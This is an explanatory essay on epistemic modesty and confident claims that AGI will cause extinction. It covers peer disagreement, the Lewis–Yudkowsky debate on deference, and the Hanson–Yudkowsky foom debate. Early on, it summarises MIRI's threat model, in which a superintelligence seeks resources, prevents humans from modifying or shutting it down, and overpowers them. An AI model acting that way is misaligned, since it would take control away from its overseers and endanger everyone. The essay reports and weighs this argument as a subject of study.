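# Epistemic modesty and confident arguments that AGI threatens human existence

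## What epistemic modesty asks of someone judging extinction claims

Epistemic modesty means lowering confidence in one's own reasoning because one may be wrong and because other people disagree. Philosophers have developed the idea mostly through small cases, such as two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different answers. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), critics use it against the claim that AI more capable than humans will probably kill everyone. Some researchers put the chance above 90%. The critics reply that nobody is justified in being that confident about an unprecedented event when the argument is long and many informed people reject its conclusion. Defenders of the claim answer that a new danger always lacks precedents, and that the same objection applies to people who confidently dismiss the danger.

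### The claim and its vocabulary

In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential. Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. The exact definition remains unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value.

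Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. People use the term loosely, but *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

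The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have studied alignment for two decades, sets out the confident argument in *The Problem*. It argues that leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a human can, and that progress is unlikely to stop at the human level. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently, whatever they are. Developers grow such systems through training and have no reliable way to choose the goals that result, so a superintelligence would probably have aims nobody intended. Gathering resources and preventing humans from changing it or switching it off would help it achieve almost any such aims, and it would outcompete humans in a conflict. Many of the problems appear only once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers must succeed on the first critical try.

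MIRI's research leadership concludes that, without an aggressive near-term policy response, the chance of extinction is above 90%. The first premise is now hard to dispute as a description of what the companies expect. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked AI labs in November 2026 to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. People disagree about the later premises. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review much the same reasoning under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and present it as holding under certain assumptions. One can take the argument seriously in that form without putting the chance of extinction anywhere near 90%.

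That 90% is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. A person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster is informally called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that named experts' figures range from 0% to almost 100%. People usually check credences for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because there is no series of repeated cases, and nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction that came true.

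An inside view is a forecast built from a causal model of the particular case, as when a couple planning a new kitchen add up the days for plumbing, tiling and painting. An outside view is a forecast based on a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar, as when the couple ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. MIRI's argument is an inside view. Anyone who wants an outside view of superintelligence must first decide what it resembles, and that choice largely determines the forecast. The record of failed prophecies of doom suggests a low risk of extinction, while the fate of species that met a more capable competitor suggests a high one.

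### Three forms of modesty

Deference is the form of modesty in which people move their credence towards that of peers or experts. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says he defers to his local weather forecaster, so if she puts the chance of rain at 60%, he does too. But his deference has a limit, since he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. Some writers would defer much more widely. Gregory Lewis, for example, defended deference as a general policy in 2017.

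Discounting means trusting an argument less the longer, more detailed or less tested it is. A traveller whose route has four connections, each 90% likely to work, has only about a 66% chance of making all of them if the delays are independent, even though each step may look sensible. An argument can also deserve discounting before anyone has disagreed with it. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, imagines coming up with an appealing new philosophical theory alone in an armchair. The record of philosophy is ample evidence that people who think up such theories tend to be wrong, and that should moderate the inventor's confidence.

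Suspending judgment means giving no forecast or number. A mechanic who hears an unfamiliar noise over the telephone may refuse to estimate the cost of the repair, which is more honest than guessing. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records two speakers who took this position on AI. They held that doom scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, or attribute to machines intentions they cannot have, so assigning these scenarios a probability is invalid.

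Deferring, discounting and suspending judgment can lead to different conclusions about the same claim. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, then learns that people she regards as her equals on the subject average 20%. If she defers, she raises her estimate. If she discounts, she probably keeps it low, because the arguments behind the 20% are long and untested. If she suspends judgment, she gives up her 2% without adopting their 20%. A man who starts at 95% and hears about the same group would lower his estimate if he deferred, and probably also if he discounted. If he suspended judgment, he would have no estimate. So an appeal to modesty that doesn't specify the response sounds decisive against a very confident pessimist, but its implications for anyone else are much less clear.

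Someone who discounts the argument for extinction still needs some view of what happens when superintelligence arrives. In a version of *The problem* (2025) posted on LessWrong, MIRI's researchers warn against inferring from ignorance of the specifics that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. They argue that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a related point in their 2025 book by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, one can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a human without predicting a single move. If they are right, the argument is less like the traveller's itinerary than it looks, since its conclusion does not depend on the details of any one story. A rule about long arguments cannot settle whether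 they are right, because that depends on facts about AI.

### Humility and caution are different things

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that people make mistakes. Members of LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument has taken place, distinguish that general humility from what they call modest epistemology, the view that because people are fallible, they should move towards average opinion even when they have strong arguments against it. This is close to deference, combined with a preference for the outside view. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for modest epistemology. Yudkowsky has argued against it at length, though he counts humility as a virtue. His views are consistent, because a person can look hard for errors, expect to find some, and still end up with an unpopular belief.

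Caution in action is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor, Laksha, deciding between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues all think it is a close call. She should suspend judgement about which treatment is better, but she still has to choose one, because delaying for days would in effect be choosing against surgery.

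The same holds for AI, where delay and haste are both choices. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in *Book Review*, was less confident than they were that everyone would die, but still thought it probable and judged building superintelligence under present conditions "highly unwise". Given what is at stake, a much lower probability could support the same judgement. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said it would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. His main reasons were to improve the model's security and alignment, and someone can find those reasons good without thinking extinction likely.

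### Why disagreement counts as evidence

It is not obvious that someone who has studied a question should give weight to another person's opinion. The standard case for doing so comes from Christensen (2007), *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five people have dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill equally. One works out in his head that each share is $43. His friend, just as confident, gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they differ she is right as often as he is. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the man should become less confident in $43 and probably treat the two answers as about equally likely.

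The friend who gets a different total is an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as good at reasoning on the question as the man himself. Her answer is evidence that one of them has made a mistake, even though it adds no new information about the bill. That his own total still looks right to him is no reason to favor it, because he knew before dinner that it would look right in any such disagreement, and he would have said then that either of them was equally likely to be wrong. Similarly, if his watch reads 4:10 and hers, of the same make, reads 4:20, he has no reason to trust his more because he is wearing it.

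Christensen concludes from this that a person should judge who made the mistake without relying on the reasoning under dispute, and should move towards the other's view to the extent that his own error explains the disagreement as well as hers does. He can sometimes keep his view. If the friend had announced shares of $450, more than the entire bill, he could ignore her answer, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic and she evidently hadn't done it.

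Both sides of the AGI dispute tend to think they are in the $450 case, where the other person's answer is so clearly wrong that they can dismiss it. One side finds it obvious that humans would lose to a superior opponent, and the other finds it absurd that a computer program could cause extinction. Elga considers a similar bill, where two friends arrive at $28 and $280 and each finds the other's answer insane. If each friend has turned out to be right in about half of such past disputes, neither has good reason to favor their own answer.

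Elga defends the equal weight view, on which a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as his own. He imagines two equally good judges who disagree about which horse won a race. Suppose one of them could reasonably stay 70% confident that he was right. After a long series of such disagreements, he could become extremely confident that he was the better judge, with no outside information about the results, merely by counting most of the disagreements as the other judge's mistakes. That is absurd, so he should not have favoured his own conclusion.

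An obvious objection is that epistemic modesty would make everyone spineless, since clever people disagree about nearly every interesting question. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents on complicated subjects as peers. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth gets this sort of question wrong.

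AGI also raises many connected questions. Someone who thinks training cannot instil reliable goals will see a critic who thinks it can as mistaken about much else besides extinction. Elga's reply therefore lets both camps keep their convictions, because each can decline to treat the other as peers, but deference then changes nobody's mind. Track records on neutral questions would help, but people first have to agree on which questions are neutral.

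Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view in favor of what he calls the total evidence view, on which what peers should believe after disagreeing depends on both the original evidence and the fact that each reacted to it as they did. Suppose two peers with the same evidence give a hypothesis credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence in fact supports 0.2. The equal weight view says both should move to 0.5, but Kelly finds it implausible that the peer who read the evidence correctly should revise as much as the one who badly overestimated it. On the total evidence view, the answer would fall somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

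Another of his cases seems to me a stronger objection to deference within a like-minded group. Two peers hold credences of 0.7 and 0.9 when their evidence supports only 0.3. Once they average their credences to 0.8, they are perfectly reasonable according to the equal weight view.

Kelly still thinks disagreement should affect our confidence. He imagines a mathematician who has a sound proof of a conjecture, but whose colleagues, consulted one by one, all reject it. She should become less confident, even though she is right, and the more peers she consults, the more their opinions count relative to the proof. So a researcher with a good argument that AGI threatens human existence may stay closer to her own estimate than the equal weight view allows, but she may not ignore the people who remain unpersuaded. I doubt the two views differ much in practice for an outsider who cannot tell which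 side has read the evidence correctly.

It is also unclear whether disagreement between peers means that one of them is in error. Kelly points out that the equal weight view appears to assume that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, which he regards as an extreme claim. If he is right, some of the spread in p(doom) may come from reasonable people starting with different assumptions. A case in Christensen's 2007 paper makes this harder to accept. Two doctors weigh the same evidence differently. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident in it. It would be strange for the first doctor to grant that the other's opinion is exactly as well supported as his and order the treatment anyway.

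Modesty is itself one of these contested philosophical positions, as Christensen's 2026 paper acknowledges, so a consistently modest person cannot be very sure of it either. And the diners can always take out a calculator, which the parties to the AGI dispute cannot. An appeal to modesty in that dispute therefore needs checking case by case, with four questions:

1. Which form of modesty does the speaker invoke? A survey of experts can support deference, but it is no reason to refuse a number.
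2. Whose confidence does it lower, and in which direction does it push their estimate? The same rule may bring a pessimist down from 95% and a sceptic up from 1%.
3. When would it mislead? Averaging fails when the whole group has misread the evidence, and distrust of untested arguments fails when the danger is real and new.
4. Does anyone know how the matter turned out? Where the outcome is in, it is possible to see whether the modest estimate came closer than the confident one, though a single outcome rarely settles whether a probability was reasonable.

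## Lewis and Yudkowsky on deferring to other people's judgement, 2017

At the end of October 2017, two long arguments about epistemic modesty appeared and reached opposite conclusions. Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, published "In defence of epistemic modesty" on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to help others. Eliezer Yudkowsky began serialising *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when someone can expect to do better than experts and institutions.

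Neither work is mainly about AI, but one of Yudkowsky's opening examples comes from his own field. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he recalls that almost nobody in academia worked on alignment before 2015, and asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do.

### One reading among many

Lewis thinks people should base their credences almost entirely on those of their peers and superiors, and give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other peer.

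Lewis starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all the other's reasons, and at the end Adam is 80% confident and Beatrice 40%. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows the two are equally reliable, so he says 60%. Over ten thousand such trees, Oliver would make smaller errors this way than by always favouring one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally reliable, so Lewis concludes that they should say 60% too.

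Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already accounts for the shape of the leaves, in reply to the objection that it seems odd for Adam to set aside what he knows about them. If Adam moved to 60% and then edged back up because the leaves still looked convincing, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If a hundred people make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically a tenth of one person's. Expertise also matters. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, and nobody who can read both would average the two. He therefore wants people to follow an idealised consensus, which gives more weight to better-informed people and corrects for known biases. In practice, this means finding the group most likely to know the answer and believing what its members agree on. If they disagree,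 one should have little confidence in any answer.

Most of the essay is about the excuses people make for not deferring. A student in an introductory economics class may think she has a decisive argument that a minimum wage destroys jobs. But 38 American economists polled on whether it would reduce low-skilled employment were fairly evenly divided, and all of them knew her argument. Someone with new evidence should show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds. Someone who thinks the experts are biased must answer the question "How are you better?", since an amateur may share the bias and lack the experts' other advantages.

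These replies pose a problem for anyone who is nearly certain that AGI will kill everyone, because the main arguments have been public for years and many informed people still reject them. They pose an equal problem for anyone who thinks humans could obviously unplug a dangerous machine, because the researchers who worry about extinction have already heard that argument.

### What to report and what to act on

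Deference can give one person's judgement too much weight. Suppose Adam sticks to 80% while Beatrice, whose own assessment was 40%, announces 60%. Charlie then looks at the tree and also arrives at 40%. If he averages his figure with the two he has heard, he gets 60%, but the average of the three original assessments is 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's assessment one and a half times, because Beatrice had already averaged it with her own.

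Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences. The "credence by my lights" is what someone's own assessment of the evidence supports. The "credence all things considered" also takes account of what other people think. Lewis thinks people should usually report the first, because others can then combine the reports without double counting. They should act on the second, because it is more likely to be accurate.

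The distinction also answers the complaint that modest people live off other people's thinking and never discover anything. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory while believing that it is probably wrong, since a community of such researchers will sometimes find something important. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own unorthodox view of monetary policy but says that, if he were made dictator, he should implement the consensus policy. Lewis admits that working this way may be psychologically difficult, and that people who do groundbreaking work may generally have to be overconfident.

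A commenter familiar with MIRI suggested splitting the numbers further, into what someone's model implies, what they believe after allowing for the model being wrong, and what they believe after hearing from their peers. The first adjustment is discounting and the second is deference. People rarely give this breakdown when they publish a p(doom). A researcher who says 10% may have worked it out alone, or may have started at 40% and moved towards more optimistic colleagues. Averaging the two kinds of answer in a survey repeats Charlie's mistake.

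### Averaging 90% and 1%

Suppose two peers put the chance of extinction from AI at 90% and 1%. The plain average is 45.5%. The other common method is to average in log-odds. A credence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(9 × 1/99) ≈ 0.30

Odds of 0.30 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 23%, half the plain average. The methods also respond differently when one peer's estimate becomes more extreme.

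| The two credences | Plain average | Log-odds average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 1% | 45.5% | 23% |
| 90% and 0.01% | 45.0% | 2.9% |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 50% |

The plain average hardly changes when the optimist lowers their estimate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but the log-odds average falls by a factor of eight. Which average is better depends on how one interprets the disagreement. If one of the peers has the right model and nobody can tell which, the plain average is appropriate, because there is an even chance that the answer is 90%. If both are making noisy estimates of how strongly the same evidence points, the log-odds average makes more sense.

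Sometimes both ways of averaging give the wrong answer. Lewis cites a puzzle from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two people each see a different one of two tossed coins. Both coins have landed heads, so each person gives a 50% chance that both are heads. Once they hear each other's answers, they should both say 100%, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero. Lewis concedes that simple averaging doesn't quite work as a general rule, and hopes that a more precise rule would give much the same results. It probably would for oak trees, but for extinction, "meet in the middle" can mean either of two answers that differ by a factor of two, even when everyone agrees on who the peers are. Neither answer is close to the optimist's 1%.

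### When a consensus is hard to beat

Yudkowsky accepts that outsiders should defer on some questions. His best example is the price of one large company's shares relative to another's over the next few months. Firms pay physicists large sums to find errors in these prices, and the physicists soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. An amateur who thinks he has found an error is therefore probably wrong.

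Without some of those conditions, the conclusion changes. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 foolish buyers are bidding for 10,000 houses. Investors can see that prices will fall, but they cannot bet against a particular house, so the houses stay overpriced. He calls such a market inexploitable, meaning that an outsider can know the price is wrong and still be unable to profit from it.

Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate when it fails to do something valuable that many of its members would like it to do. In his toy model of academia, researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring few citations and little prestige may never happen, since an altruistic researcher can't find a funder and an altruistic funder can't find a researcher. He sorts the causes of such failures into three groups: the people who decide don't benefit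 from deciding well, information is unevenly spread, or everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium.

This answers the question about alignment research well. Academics had little to gain from working on it before 2015, so the lack of papers was weak evidence that the problem was unimportant or hopeless. Lewis himself counts AI as the rationalist community's one big win. But an analysis of incentives can only explain why few people looked at a problem. It can't show what they would have found, so someone can be right that academia neglected the risk from AGI and still have no grounds for putting that risk at 90%.

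In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky also warns people who share his view against plunging into problems without checking whether those problems are inexploitable. He says people who do this usually fail because they assume that being better on the dimension they care about is enough to win.

### The Bank of Japan

The main test case in the book is Japanese monetary policy. Yudkowsky had read Sumner and other economics bloggers and concluded that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. A friend asked how he could claim to know this. Part of his answer was that the Bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could control the money supply. Investors who saw the error couldn't make money from it, because share prices already reflected it. He would not have been surprised to find the Bank either competent or incompetent,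 so he felt free to believe the bloggers whose arguments seemed sound.

Then, in 2013, the Bank began creating money on a huge scale under a new governor. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been trending downward and immediately grew by 2.3%. Barnett (2023) disputes this apparent vindication in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. He checked the official figures and found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in the trend afterwards.

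Kihara reported that the Bank later reviewed the policy and found that the stimulus had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. In an economy of roughly $5 trillion a year, that is less than $100 billion annually, so the gains would take more than a decade to reach $1 trillion. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) reported in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* that the Bank also concluded the easing had not been effective enough to anchor inflation at its 2% target. From 2013 until 2022, Japan did not have the sustained inflation that the bloggers wanted, so we can only guess at the full benefit of their policy.

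Economists still disagree about it. Sumner has called the figure of trillions excessive, though he thinks there is substantial evidence that the easing helped. Kumakura (2016) argued in *Japan's Monetary Policy Misadventure* that the easing was misconceived, partly because Japan's deflation had been slight and much of it was a statistical artefact.

Yudkowsky was probably right that monetary easing by the Bank of Japan would help the economy, but he probably overestimated how much. It is also doubtful that he was immodest in Lewis's sense. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank, and Lewis objects that he took the argument from a recognised authority. A modest reader who treated economists in general as the experts, rather than the Bank's governors, could also have favoured easing, but would have been less likely to expect trillions of dollars from it.

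### Is modesty selective?

Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, given that most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky thinks this reply undermines the man's case for modesty. If a modest person may trust his own reasoning about God over the beliefs of most people, he must have some way of deciding when to trust himself, and other people can use it too.

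Yudkowsky tries to state the rule behind modesty and show that it has absurd consequences. Under this rule, people should judge their reliability only by a very general class they belong to, such as people who think they reason well, and ignore what sets them apart from others in that class. Most dreamers think they are awake. If a third of the people who think they are awake are dreaming, the rule implies that a reader of this page should put the chance that she is asleep at about 33%.

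The dream argument succeeds against that rule, but Lewis doesn't hold the rule. He allows for differences in knowledge, intelligence and independence, and his answer about God is more consistent than "just no". He puts the chance that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounts popular belief because people don't arrive at it independently, and he notes that better-informed people tend to be atheists. But he won't go close to zero, because some very able people are religious. He puts the chance that Jesus was resurrected at about 1 in 200.

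Lewis published these figures because the researcher Carl Shulman had suggested that strong modesty would lead him either to hold absurd credences or to quietly abandon the method. Readers may disagree about whether 10% is absurd. The suggestion that he would abandon the method is harder to answer, since Lewis had to use his own judgement to decide whose religious beliefs to discount.

Yudkowsky also suspects that modesty appeals to people for emotional reasons. Some are so afraid of failing in public that they attempt only what they are sure they can do. Others feel that a person of low status has no business attempting something important, and rebuke anyone who tries. He observes that people accuse the ambitious of overconfidence all the time but hardly ever accuse anyone of underconfidence, although the two mistakes are symmetrical.

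None of this shows that modest people are wrong, which is why Yudkowsky leaves it until after his other arguments. But someone in a debate about AGI who urges modesty only on pessimists is using it to defend a conclusion he already holds.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising a session to see what happened. The script failed. He was surprised that she had heard all his reasons, still disagreed, and was right, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. He defers similarly to Nick Bostrom. Lewis thinks people should assume by default that others are their peers, whereas Yudkowsky treats people as peers only after they have shown him that they are.

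### Spotting the experts' mistakes

In the discussion under his essay, Lewis reduced the immodest position to two claims: that expert groups fail fairly often in ways that let a reasonable outsider do better, and that outsiders can reliably identify these cases. *Inadequate Equilibria* mostly defends the first claim, but the second is harder to establish.

Suppose experts are wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A talented outsider notices 8 of the 10 errors, but she also mistakenly sees errors in a fifth of the other 90 cases, or 18. She therefore disagrees with the experts 26 times and is right 8 times, or 31% of the time. That is about three times better than disagreeing at random, but she is still wrong in most of her disagreements. If the experts were wrong on 30 questions, the same skill would make her right in 63% of her disagreements.

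Lewis's impression of successful contrarians matches the lower figure. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses do better than chance but are right no more than half the time. He thinks a good contrarian's dissent should lower people's confidence in the consensus but not lead them to adopt the contrarian's view.

The two men disagree about how often experts fail, and neither has a good count. Yudkowsky admits several wrong judgements, including his support for a theory about the causes of obesity and a bet he lost because AI improved faster than he expected. Shulman credits him with striking successes but thinks that he overestimates how often fields are dysfunctional, and that he should check more carefully for good reasons behind a standard practice. Shulman's view seems a fair reading of the evidence in the book, though a few memorable cases chosen by the participants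 aren't enough to establish how often experts fail.

A contrarian doesn't need to be right often if testing his ideas is cheap. When standard light therapy failed to relieve his wife's severe winter depression, Yudkowsky spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs for their home. She largely recovered the first winter and improved in the second. One patient's recovery proves little about the treatment, but Yudkowsky risked only $600 by trying it. Lewis could have approved of the experiment while doubting that it would work. Nobody can run a similarly cheap test of the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone.

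### Turning modesty on itself

Lewis concedes that most epistemologists reject views as deferential as his. A consistent deferrer should apparently defer to them and stop deferring.

His solution is to be modest about everything except modesty itself. Elga proposed a similar exception for the equal weight view in 2010. Christensen finds this kind of exception unconvincing because people form their views about rationality through the same sort of thinking that leads them astray elsewhere in philosophy. Someone who is unsure of every contested theory except her own theory of rationality still has to explain how she alone got that one right.

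Christensen prefers to drop the exception. He imagines Modini, a beginning philosophy student who forms her beliefs modestly. She meets other students who say that a rational person relies on her own mind and ignores evidence that she is fallible. Since they know more philosophy than she does, she modestly concludes that they are probably right. Yet she keeps forming her other beliefs modestly, which she now regards as irrational.

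Most philosophers would expect that to be a mistake, and usually it is. If a man learns that a lack of oxygen has impaired his reasoning, he has evidence both that his calculation is irrational and that his answer is false, so he should lose confidence in the answer. Modini has learned only that her beliefs probably fail a standard of independence. This isn't evidence that they are false, so Christensen thinks she can reasonably carry on.

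If Lewis is right, people can practise modesty without being sure of the theory behind it. He adds that many of his opponents defend a right to hold firm without claiming that doing so makes anyone more accurate. The objection does weaken a version of modesty that admits no doubt about itself. But it doesn't support any particular confident belief about AGI, because philosophers' rejection of strong deference has no bearing on whether training can give a machine reliable goals.

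### How deference slows a group's learning

A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd of people guessing the weight of a cow one after another. Each person combines a direct observation with the average of the guesses so far and announces the result. The more they defer to the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Individual guesses are most accurate at about 78% deference. Below that level, everyone is tempted to free-ride, because each person would guess more accurately by ignoring the cow and repeating the average, even though the group would learn less. The commenter had not published the simulations and warned that the results depended on the assumptions.

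The slowdown follows from the setup. When nobody defers, the hundredth person moves the average a hundredth of the way towards their own observation. At 90% deference, they move it only a thousandth of the way, so early errors persist. In the long run, a crowd that doesn't defer needs four times as many guesses to halve its error, while a crowd at 90% deference needs about a thousand times as many.

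People in this model announce their combined guesses, which Lewis tells them not to do. If they announced their direct observations and used their combined guesses only for their own decisions, the group would learn as fast as possible. So the simulation supports his rule about reporting and is not an objection to deferring in private. But it also shows how much depends on people following the rule, and another commenter worried that calls for modesty would lead people to state only their deferential view.

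Honest reporting can't correct errors that people share. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.25, averaging their views can't reduce the group's error below half of one person's, however large the group is. Lewis complained that effective altruists and rationalists preach independence while deferring heavily to a few "thought leaders". To the extent that he was right, the views of a hundred worried members of those communities count as far fewer than a hundred independent judgements of the evidence on AGI. The same applies to sceptics who all learned their doubts from the same teachers.

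### Questions without established experts

Lewis acknowledges that some questions have no obvious experts, and says his own work on biological risks was close to such a case. He suggests consulting people in neighbouring fields. He also imagines a crowd of people at least as reasonable as himself studying the question, and asks whether he would expect them to agree with him. This can temper someone's enthusiasm for a pet theory, but it gives them no new information, because they can only guess the crowd's opinion from what they already know.

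Lewis more usefully suggests breaking up the question. A person could defer to different specialists on each part and work out for themselves how the parts fit together. For example, some astronomers once dismissed space travel as infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they had no expertise in whether an engine could produce it.

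Deferring to experts helps with only some parts of the argument about AGI. Machine learning researchers know a great deal about how training shapes behaviour, but no profession has answered before whether a much more capable system would overpower humanity, and people dispute who counts as an expert on AI risk. Shulman pointed out that deciding who is a peer or a superior on a given question often requires examining the arguments themselves. A person who hoped to avoid judging the argument that AGI threatens extinction may therefore have to judge much of it to choose whom to follow.

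If that fails too, and able people remain divided among several camps with no sign of which is closer to the truth, Lewis recommends giving up on a confident answer. On many philosophical questions that does little harm, but a person without a confident answer about extinction still has to decide which precautions to support.

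## Hanson and Yudkowsky on comparing AGI with past technologies, 2008

In November 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on a blog they shared about how suddenly AI could become powerful. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could start small and improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event people nicknamed "foom". Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's argument rested on new and untested ideas. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

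Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. These are not estimates of the chance of extinction because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still leave people alone.

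### Tools that improve tools

Yudkowsky argued that an AI working on AI would use its discoveries to improve its own intelligence. Humans have not done the equivalent. Evolution produced human brains and human brains produced science, but scientists have not used their discoveries to build themselves better brains. He compared the effect of this feedback to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. He expected an AI that put much of its effort into improving itself either to barely improve or to improve explosively, depending on whether the feedback passed a threshold.

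A simple series shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it find further improvements worth k times as much. A first gain of size 1 then leads to a second of size k, a third of size k², and so on. If k is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5 and 10 for k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help improve each other and to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

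The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks the team fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

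Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He thought Engelbart's loop was far too weak to take off, because a mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't make her any smarter.

### Hanson's forecast from economic growth

Hanson based his forecast on long-run growth. He counted about four times when a much faster way of growing had appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred from the timing and size of these jumps that another was perhaps overdue. The next jump would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month.

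Hanson's forecast is an outside view but hardly a conservative one, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. It differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in who benefits. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed this to information leaking between competitors, which lets those who fall behind copy the leaders.

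### One event in four reference classes

Other people could take an outside view of AGI and get a completely different answer. Applying the same rule to four reference classes shows how much the answer depends on the class. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something happened in s out of n past cases, the chance of it happening next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The added numbers keep a short record from producing a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Here the event is the end of the group at risk, and the first two counts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

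| AGI classed with | Past cases | Cases that ended the group | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed predictions of doom | 100 prophecies | 0 | 1% |
| New technologies | 50 major inventions | 0 | 2% |
| Jumps in growth | Farming and industry | 0 | 25% |
| More capable species | 4 other human species that met *Homo sapiens* | 4 | 83% |

The forecast for the same AI ranges from 1% to 83%, depending on the reference class. The classes also imply different speeds of change. A new technology usually takes decades to spread, so people have time to fix its faults, whereas Hanson's next jump in growth would be over in a few years.

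None of the four figures is very reliable. The 25% mainly reflects the small sample of two cases. The 83% falls to 38% if the class also includes the seven living species of great apes other than humans, all of which have survived so far. Researchers also still dispute why the other human species died out. The record for the first three classes could not have contained a human extinction, however dangerous the cases were, because anyone who counts past cases belongs to a species that survived them.

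### Yudkowsky's charge and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky accused Hanson of settling the question by his choice of category. To use one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there." He argued that grouping those events together requires first deciding, from some idea of what caused them, that sudden growth is their important feature. On his account, the outside view therefore already contains an inside view that nobody has defended.

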